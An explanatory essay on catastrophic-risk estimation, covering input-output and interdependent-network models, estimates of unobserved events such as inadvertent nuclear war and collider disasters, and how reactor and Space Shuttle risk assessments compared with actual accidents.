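Vanniya Perumal and colleagues limit substitution instead of allowing it freely or ruling it out. In their model of the 12 Dutch provinces, they set how far an industry can raise production after a disaster and how far trade between two provinces can grow. When every factory in South Holland loses 10% of its capacity and trade can double, the damage is €34.5 million a day if no industry can raise production. It falls to €15.1 million a day if industries elsewhere can produce 2.5% more. But if trade cannot grow, the same 2.5% hardly reduces shortages, because the goods do not reach the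 people who need them.

The same run shows the gains that the IIM omits. With flexible trade, North Holland's output rises by €16.8 million a day as its factories replace South Holland's lost output, while Utrecht's output falls by €15.1 million. With fixed proportions, North Holland would also have shown a loss.

The Dutch model also has thresholds. Vanniya Perumal and colleagues simulated shutting down South Holland's chemical industry in steps. Up to a loss of 10%, imports fill the gap and there are no shortages. Between 10% and 80%, final users and export customers get less and less. Beyond 80%, their supply cannot be cut further, so the shortage reaches other industries and spreads sharply to other provinces. If neither production nor trade can expand, shortages start at once and the sharp spread begins at 60%. In either case, any loss of oil refining causes shortages, because Rotterdam's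 refineries make more than 95% of the country's output and no other province can replace them.

This is more believable than a straight line, and it ranks industries better. Food and drink is one of the largest Dutch industries, but its factories are spread over the country, so it is less critical than its size suggests. The thresholds are less certain because they depend on settings the researchers chose, and because the model has no stocks of goods that could delay a shortage.

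### Checking against real disasters

Haimes and colleagues report a multiregional version of the IIM that divides Louisiana's losses in the month after Katrina into direct and indirect losses for each industry. *Electricity Supply Interruptions* (Poudineh and Jamasb, 2017) applies the dynamic IIM to power cuts across 101 sectors of the Scottish economy. Such studies estimate losses. To test the model, analysts would need to measure the indirect losses independently, which is difficult because no firm records the orders it would have received without the disaster.

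The IIM's ranking of industries by lost production would be easier to check than a total, because statistical offices publish production by industry. One could compare the two after a long regional blackout. The basic model also spreads effects evenly over a region, which the pattern of crude oil supplies after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita contradicts. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and it was one reason for building the version with several regions.

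### Networks that collapse suddenly

Physicists have modelled coupled systems differently, and Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published the best-known model in 2010. It has two networks, which can be pictured as power stations joined by lines and control centres joined by data links. Each power station supplies electricity to one control centre, which in turn runs that station. A station or centre works only if its partner works and it is connected to the main body of its own network.

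When some power stations fail, their control centres lose power. This cuts other control centres off from the main body of the data network, so the power stations they control stop too. Those stoppages isolate more power stations, and the cycle repeats. Whether the failures die out or spread through the whole system depends on how many stations failed at the start.

The mathematics is short if the networks are very large and the links are random. Let p be the share of power stations that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per station, and S the share still working at the end. In a single network, the chance that none of a station's links leads to the main body is e⁻ᵏˢ, so

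S = p(1 − e⁻ᵏˢ)

With two networks, a station and its partner must both be connected, and the bracket is squared:

S = p(1 − e⁻ᵏˢ)²

The squared bracket changes the way the system fails. The table gives the share still working when k is 4.

| Initial failures | One network | Two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
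| 39% | 54% | 0% |

As stations fail, the connected core of a single network shrinks steadily and disappears only when 75% of them have failed. In the dependent pair, the core drops from more than a third of the stations to nothing as failures rise from 38% to 39%, because the second equation has no solution except S = 0 once pk falls below about 2.46.

The sudden drop depends heavily on the assumption that every station needs a partner. If initial failures strike both networks at random, the same reasoning shows that with k = 4 the decline is gradual as long as fewer than half of the stations have partners. Real control centres have batteries and diesel generators, and crews can run some power stations by hand, so many dependencies are partial or take hours to matter. Other features of real grids make failures worse than in the model. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other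 lines and may overload them, so failures can cascade through a grid even without a second network.

Blackouts have shown that failures can spread through a power grid and into the services that rely on it, but not that networks collapse suddenly once damage passes a threshold. Such a collapse is well established for random networks but unconfirmed in actual infrastructure. To confirm it, researchers would need either to observe the same pair of networks at several levels of damage or to have a map of the dependencies good enough to predict a collapse in advance. No operator would agree to have its network damaged for a test, and few would publish such a map.

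If real systems have such a threshold, experience of smaller failures would give little warning of it. In the table, raising failures from zero to 10% lowers the working share of the dependent pair from 96% to 84%. An engineer who extended that trend to 39% would expect about half of the stations to be working, but none would be.

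## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

In the model of two dependent networks, a record of small failures can give little warning of a large one. For some hazards, such as a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, there is no record of the large failure. Analysts still need a probability for the risk triplet, and they have several ways to produce one, each of which uses an assumption in place of the missing record.

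### What a clean record can show

Suppose that an event has the same probability p every year and has not happened in n years. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, a statistician can ask how large it could be before so long a run became less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. A hundred years without the event put the upper limit on its annual probability at about 3%, and lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million years without the event.

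In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) apply the formula to a war that starts when one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They assume that American and Russian warning systems have worked in much the same way since 1975, which gives 37 years without such a war and an upper limit of 8% on its annual probability. They expect many readers to find even this limit too high to be a useful test of a model. The true probability could be far smaller.

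Only years with the same p count towards n. If both countries had replaced their warning systems five years ago, and the earlier years no longer counted, the limit would rise to 45%. An analyst who still counted from 1975 would be assuming that the new systems were no more dangerous than the old ones, which the calculation should help to determine.

The probability of a disaster that would leave nobody to keep records is even harder to estimate. Normally, a century without the disaster is about 21 times as likely if p is 0.01% as if it is 3%, so observing one is strong evidence for the lower figure. But if people can look back only on centuries without the disaster, they will observe one whatever p is, so it isn't evidence for either figure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of estimates of existential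 risk, call this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

Humanity's survival may be some evidence of safety, even though no one could have observed human extinction. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though she could not have observed her own death. Whether survival counts as evidence is open to dispute, but this matters less for a nuclear war, which would probably leave some people alive to record it.

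The "doomsday argument" estimates the probability of human extinction from the observer's position alone. It assumes that we live at a random point in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that we live in its last fortieth. If humanity is 200,000 years old, that would leave it less than about 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues cite another version that gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. These arguments use no facts about weapons or asteroids, but their results depend heavily on how the philosopher defines the group of observers.

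### Multiplying the parts

Even if a whole system has never failed, its parts may have failed often enough to provide data for estimating the probability that it will. Suppose that a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability of disaster is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause shared by all three, such as a fault in common software. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each safeguard fails separately with a probability of 0.009. The chance of losing all three is then roughly

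0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

This is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the earlier figure. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the estimate that assumes independence to one in a hundred million, but the true figure would stay at about one in a thousand. The total would stay near one in a million only if the shared cause accounted for no more than about one failure in 10,000.

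Testing one safeguard at a time cannot reveal a shared cause of failure, because each safeguard fails 1% of the time whether or not there is one. Engineers could test all three together, but by the rule of three they would need three million trials without a joint failure to show that its probability is below one in a million. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities therefore leaves them with much the same shortage of data, unless they understand the safeguards well enough to rule out shared causes.

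Bayesian networks represent such dependence better. They are diagrams in which each part has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the parts that affect it. Beard and colleagues rate them above fault trees for rigour and for handling uncertainty. But the analyst has to fill in the tables, and when evidence is sparse the answer can depend heavily on the initial guesses.

### From near misses to a nuclear war

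Near misses are another source of data. Beard and colleagues give the example of a 0.4% chance that an asteroid of a certain size will strike the Earth in a given year. A century of records would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no strike, but it might contain many close passes. A circle centred on the Earth and ten times as wide has a hundred times the Earth's cross-sectional area, so, ignoring gravity, about one in a hundred asteroids that pass through the circle should hit the Earth. Forty passes in a century would imply 0.4 strikes per century, or about a 0.4% chance of a strike each year.

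The factor of one in a hundred comes from geometry, and there is no equivalent for human decisions. Toton and Scouras (2019) describe two close calls from 1962 in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*. In August, an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons made a navigational error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles towards the Soviet Union. It was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a radar station in Alaska detected the mistake. In October, during the Cuban missile crisis, staff at an air base in California went ahead with a scheduled missile test without Washington's knowledge, while crews there were preparing other missiles for nuclear combat.

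Toton and Scouras note that nobody has assessed how likely either event was to lead to nuclear escalation. The bomber's flight is also evidence that a safeguard worked, since the radar operators caught the error. How much the flight should raise an estimate of the risk depends on how often the operators would have missed such an error.

Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for such cases. In the American system, an alarm from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, and apparent confirmation by a second type leads to a Threat Assessment Conference. If confidence is high enough, a Missile Attack Conference follows, and the president must decide whether to launch before the supposed attack arrives. During a crisis, an alarm from a single type of sensor may be enough if staff cannot explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues model Russian procedures as equivalent.

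| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from one type of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Alarms that reach a Threat Assessment Conference | None in four years, two a year in the other three | The same records |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Past crises, chiefly Cuba |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | 0 to 1, average one third | One case, in 1995 |
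| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 1, average one half | None |

In the 1995 case, a Norwegian research rocket set off Russia's warning system, and Russia's leaders decided not to launch. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update with Bayes' theorem. After n cases without a launch, the average launch probability is 1/(n + 2), which is one half before any cases and one third after one. These figures mostly reflect the starting assumption and provide little information about how presidents behave.

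The model draws values for all the inputs 10,000 times. The resulting annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war has a mean of 2%, a median of 0.9%, and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The number of recorded alarms affects the estimate less than one might expect. Suppose that one country has held two Threat Assessment Conferences a year for 37 years and has never taken one further. By the same Bayesian rule, the average chance that the next one goes further is 1/76. Multiplying this by two alarms a year and an assumed one-third chance that going further leads to a launch gives 0.88% a year. With only one alarm a year, the chance of going further rises to 1/39, and the estimate is 0.85%. Halving the number of alarms barely changes the estimate because it also leaves fewer examples of people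 handling an alarm correctly, which raises the estimated chance that each alarm goes further. Barrett and colleagues report a weaker version of this effect in their full model. In the simplified version, the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of years without an alarm going further and the assumed one-third chance of a launch.

The absence of a war so far does not narrow the range much either. The chance of 37 years without a war is 99% if the annual probability is 0.02%, and 47% if it is 2%. Barrett and colleagues compare their median with an estimate by Martin Hellman, who put the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year. The agreement is weak support for their median, because they took their figures for the chance of a crisis from Hellman, and his estimate also covers wars that start in other ways.

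They advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular figures. One of their comparisons is between keeping missile submarines near the other country's coast and moving them away. If staff take an average of y minutes to explain an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the model gives a probability of e^(−w/y) that time runs out before staff explain it. With y at 3.5 minutes, this is about 1% for a distant launch, which allows 16 minutes, but nearly 100% for a launch from a nearby submarine, which allows almost none. In the model, moving both countries' submarines away cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

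Such a comparison is probably more reliable than the total, because an error in the chance of a launch affects both the figure before the move and the one after it. But the size of the benefit still depends on the assumptions. If leaders never launch in calm times, moving the submarines cuts the median risk tenfold instead of threefold.

### Borrowed data and expert judgement

Another approach, the hierarchical coordinated Bayesian model, uses data from similar systems. It groups data from several perspectives, much as HHM decomposes a system, and then combines direct records with indirect ones. Haimes and colleagues, who recommend the model for extreme events, say that this reduces the variance of an estimate and makes it more accurate than direct estimation would.

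A simple example shows the principle. Suppose that a city's levee has held for 20 years, while similar levees elsewhere have failed at a rate of 1% a year. If the analyst gives the other levees the same weight as 100 years of local records, the estimate for the city is

(100 × 1% + 20 × 0%) ÷ 120 ≈ 0.83% a year

With a weight of only ten years, the estimate is 0.33%. Pooling makes the estimate more stable, but it improves accuracy only if the other levees are similar enough to justify the weight given to them. The weight is a guess when a disaster has no close analogues.

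When there are no suitable records, analysts turn to expert opinion. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied on it at least in part, including every source on AI. The usual test of such opinions is calibration. For example, events that a well-calibrated expert gives a 10% probability happen about a tenth of the time. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training can make most people's estimates of their own uncertainty reliable, but few people who have estimated existential risks report having had any.

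In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organizers know or can soon check, and those who do better get more weight. Several studies have found that this weighting predicts better than simple averaging. But nobody can test an expert on global catastrophes, so applying the method to them relies on the assumption that skill at forecasting next year's events carries over, which it may.

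Small probabilities are hard to check even for ordinary events. Suppose an expert assigns a probability of one in a thousand to each of 300 separate events. The expected number that happen is 0.3 if she is right and three if the true chance is one in a hundred. Detecting a similar tenfold error in one-in-a-million estimates would take about 300,000 of them.

The estimate also depends on how analysts combine experts' answers. If one expert says one in a hundred and another says one in a million, the ordinary average is about one in 200, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is one in 10,000. Beard and colleagues point out that medians can also be inconsistent. Suppose three experts give a technology a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving and, in the same order, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of causing disaster if it does. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but multiplying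 each expert's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the experts share. For nuclear terrorism, Barrett and colleagues used Senator Richard Lugar's survey of security experts. They suspect that its design led respondents to give higher figures than they believed, and asking more people the same question would not have corrected this.

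Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts usually answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This can alert the group to a mistake that one member has noticed, but experts with the same training may all miss the same mistake.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

All these methods give a probability on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when the result is very small, the chance of a mistake in the analysis may matter more than the result itself. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the analysis is sound. Then

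P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that it gives one in a billion, that one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance if this one is flawed. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

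Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that did not include radioactive heating. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. For errors in calculation, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies suggesting that 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get.

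Their main case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it could produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert the Earth into a different form of matter. One influential analysis, based on similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in space, put the probability of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

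Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters are rare. Their limit on the risk from colliders was one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier figure, so the physicists' conclusion was right even though their argument was unsound.

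For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires the probability of catastrophe, P(X), to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, then the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the risk.

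P(X|not A) is difficult to choose. A physicist who learns that a safety argument has failed should return to the probability she would have given the disaster without it, which might already have been extremely low. If it were one in a million, the second term would be one in ten billion, or 0.65 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues ask anyone who wants to use such a figure to defend it, which seems fair when the whole population is at stake, but they do not show that the figure is too low.

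P(not A) is also less certain than the retraction figures suggest, because they come from biomedical papers and include many kinds of flaw, while only flaws that hide a danger matter here. Counting only those flaws lowers P(not A) but raises P(X|not A). An analyst has to use the same definition of a flaw for both estimates, because combining a P(not A) based on a broad definition with a P(X|not A) based on a narrow one would exaggerate the risk.

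One objection to Ord and colleagues' argument is that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower than estimated. They reply that an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it. Even if there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong, the estimate in their first example still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

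A further objection is that no analysis can be certain. Ord and colleagues respond that independent arguments reduce the remaining doubt. Their example is a 2008 study of black holes at the Geneva collider. The study argues that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even if both claims are wrong, the survival of dense stars rules out a rapid threat to the Earth.

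The three arguments together are stronger than any one of them, but they may share a mistake, just as safeguards may share a cause of failure. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and a tenth of that chance comes from a shared mistake, both are wrong about one time in 900, instead of one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black hole study, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Such a figure may be correct within a model, but for the overall probability to be that low, P(not A) × P(X|not A) would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no record of human reasoning could support such confidence. The collider's later operation doesn't help much either, since even ten years without a disaster leave an upper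 limit of about 26% on the annual probability of one.

### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues rate each method from very low to high on four criteria. "Uncertainty" means how well a method handles uncertainty, and "ease of use" refers to the criterion they call "accessibility."

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
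| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Averages of expert opinion | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are informal judgements of each method in general, so a fault tree with good data on shared causes may well be better than a Bayesian network based mostly on guesses. Beard and colleagues find no single best method, but complain that researchers often repeat figures from poor studies when better ones exist.

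Seth Baum, who worked on the nuclear war model, replied in 2020. His summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, points out that the methods with the best results tend to be the hardest to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accept this trade-off in their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but argue that the field could easily improve both its results and the ease of use of its methods.

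Baum also stresses that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. The nuclear model estimates the chance that one country launches missiles by mistake. To get the chance that civilization collapses, an analyst would have to multiply this estimate by the chance that such a launch leads to collapse, which the model does not estimate.

Finally, he argues that a number matters only if it could change a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawback is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, but most actions have drawbacks. Barrett and colleagues warn that if both countries agreed to keep their submarines at a distance, one might exploit the other's trust to launch a surprise attack from close range. To decide whether the agreement is worthwhile, officials would need to compare that danger with the risk of a false alarm, and the 90%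 range for the false-alarm risk alone spans a factor of 350.

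## How risk estimates for reactors and spacecraft have held up

Unlike that range for accidental nuclear war, risk estimates for nuclear power and spaceflight can be checked against actual disasters. Engineers in both fields estimated the chance of disaster in advance, then operated reactors and spacecraft long enough for several disasters to occur.

### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its figure

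Early attempts to calculate the risk of a reactor accident failed. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a short history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts with the Hanford weapons reactors in 1953. The head of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, studying each one and combining the results. Within eight months General Electric, which ran the site, found that it couldn't get realistic answers this way, partly because its statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics.

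A 1957 government report relied on a poll of experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the result as roughly one catastrophic accident in a million years of reactor operation. In the mid-1960s a contractor calculated the probability of a major accident as between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials traced much of the error to common-cause failures, which nobody knew how to estimate.

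The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) appeared in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people for three years. They studied two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, which they treated as representative of American reactors. They used event trees to find the sequences that ended in a melted core, and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail when needed. Where they had no failure records for a part, they used data from similar equipment, simplified models or judgement. In total, they estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

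After complaints in Congress that the report's estimates looked more certain than they were, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound. They could not tell whether the original report's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure its error bounds were much too narrow.

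A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 shows why it was hard to judge whether the Rasmussen team's risk estimate was too high or too low. According to Bartel, the fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It reached many systems that a fault tree might treat as separate, which would make the estimate too low. But the operators improvised repairs and shut the reactor down safely. Rasmussen's team had found no way to give credit for improvisation, and leaving it out makes the estimate too high.

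Operating experience in 1978 was too limited to show whether Rasmussen's estimate of the core-melt probability was right. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 100 per reactor-year, which is 200 times Rasmussen's figure. One of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the true probability was well below the limit set by experience. But a 1981 journal article, also called *WASH-1400*, compared the estimate with the record of commercial and US Navy reactors and concluded that it could not be too low.

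### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. On 28 March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The pumps in the plant's secondary cooling loop stopped, and the backup pumps delivered no water because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed. The containment building kept in most of the radiation, and the public received no significant dose.

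Rasmussen's team had foreseen the general type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Before 1975, safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which empty the reactor quickly. Their study found that small leaks mattered more and predicted that the containment would hold. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC still paid too little attention to small leaks, human errors and disturbances to normal operation in its research and regulation. All three contributed to the accident six months later.

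But the fault trees for Surry contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and switched off the pumps. Surry also had a different design of steam generator, so the comparison is not exact. The accident belonged to a category on the list, but its probability was missing from the total, which shows that a complete list of categories can still omit scenarios.

### Counting melted cores

By 2014 the world had enough experience for a rough test. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper funded by NASA, count three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. They set these against about 15,000 reactor-years:

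3 ÷ 15,000 = 1 in 5,000

This is four times Rasmussen's rate. If his rate were right, the expected number of accidents would be 15,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%.

The result depends on what one counts. The last row of the table assumes about a hundred American reactors running for 40 years. The row that excludes Chernobyl keeps the same number of reactor-years for simplicity.

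| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| Each Fukushima core separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| Without Chernobyl | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 0.75 | 17% |
| United States only | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.2 | 18% |

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five core-damage events for the same reason. The 0.1% in the second row is too small because the calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when one tsunami caused all three.

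There is also no agreed list of accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016) found no public list from the International Atomic Energy Agency, so they combined lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They calculated a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites about 20 core melts since the early 1950s, but that total includes military reactors.

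Whether one can pool the world's reactors at all is a harder question. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts consider it impossible to assign a risk to a particular plant, because every reactor is unique. The paper also describes how an accident at an early experimental reactor in Idaho led to a design rule that a rise in power must tend to damp itself. The Chernobyl reactor broke that rule at low power, which is a good reason to leave it out of a test of American designs. However, the American record alone is too short to test Rasmussen's estimate, because its one accident is consistent with both his figure and a rate ten times higher.

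Defenders of nuclear power can reply that plants have improved, but there have been too few accidents to establish an improvement or rule one out. Benjamin and colleagues note that two of the three accidents came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 2,000. The third came in the next 11,000. But if three accidents fell at random over 15,000 reactor-years, at least two would land in the first 4,000 about 18% of the time. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from experience, depending on the database.

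I think Rasmussen's figure was probably too low, by a factor that could be from slightly above one to about ten. That is a respectable result for a first attempt at analyzing such a complex machine, and far better than the estimates of the 1960s.

Benjamin and colleagues defend the study further. They class only Fukushima as a known type of risk, because they attribute Three Mile Island to poor control-room instruments and Chernobyl to human errors that analysts did not model. By that count, known risks caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. But a single accident in that time is compatible with any rate from about one in 2,700 to one in 600,000 reactor-years. Calling Fukushima a known risk is also generous to the study because, as Bartel notes, the study covered only faults that start inside a plant running at full power.

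Manufacturers' risk estimates for newer reactors are much lower. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes an estimate of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for the French EPR design. By the rule of three, confirming that estimate would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or 12,000 years of operation by 400 reactors. The world's reactors had accumulated about 17,000 reactor-years by 2019, according to CleanTechnica's *Nuclear Power Is Not Safe* (2019), which cites the World Nuclear Association.

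### One wave at Fukushima

When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the staff at Fukushima Daiichi followed their emergency procedures, and emergency power was available to cool the cores. The tsunami then disabled the emergency power and other vital systems at the same time, and three cores melted.

Analysts already knew about this type of accident. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important accident sequence, and a 1990 NRC study analysed earthquakes and floods at American plants. The difficulty is in estimating how likely such an accident is. Monthly tests of a diesel generator show how often it fails to start on an ordinary day, but even a perfect test record gives no information about how it would perform under seawater.

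Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that this problem is general. They contend that the usual calculation cannot represent dependence between the event that starts an accident and the safeguards against it, and therefore gives too low a figure. Fukushima fits their description because the same tsunami threatened the plant and disabled its defences. The criticism applies less to analyses that model a flood's effect on each piece of equipment, although those still need a probability for a flood of that height.

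### The Space Shuttle

The American Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up during launch in 1986, on the program's 25th flight, and Columbia broke up during its return in 2003, killing both crews.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

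Data supported the engineers' figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care could bring it slightly below one in 100. A Shuttle needed two such rockets, which doubles the risk. NASA officials replied that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that this could mean either that the probability was close to 1.0 or that it ought to be.

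Richard Feynman's estimate for the space shuttle's main engines shows that faults that killed nobody can still be used to estimate risk. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Since three had come in the second half, he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds equals 500 engine-flights, which puts the chance of a serious failure at about one in 500 per engine per flight. NASA managers claimed one in 100,000 for the engines, as they had for the shuttle as a whole.

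With two losses in 135 flights, the actual rate was one in 68. The last column of the table gives the chance of losing at least two Shuttles in 135 flights if each estimate had been right throughout.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers before Challenger, as Feynman reports | 1 in 100,000 | About one in a million |
| NASA before Challenger, as a later official recalled | 1 in 10,000 | About one in 11,000 |
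| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| Working engineers before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Contractor's study soon after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 52% |

The official's recollection and the contractor's study come from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, and the 1998 figure comes from Benjamin and colleagues. The record rules out both optimistic figures from before Challenger, but it can't distinguish among the other three.

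Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA used its latest PRA to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources, and that it dropped sharply after each disaster. Benjamin and colleagues give her figure for the first flight as one in 12. If that is right, even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of eight.

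If the risk was one in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was about 12%. NASA may have been lucky before Challenger, or the retrospective figure may be somewhat too high, because analysts who know which parts failed may give those parts too much weight. Estimates were still optimistic after Challenger. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, note that PRAs from a dozen years after the first launch gave risks many times lower than the retrospective estimates, and attribute much of the gap to the omission of human causes.

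### Totals and weak points

A PRA estimates a total probability and ranks faults by how much they contribute to it. Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to rely much more on the ranking and to avoid using the totals uncritically.

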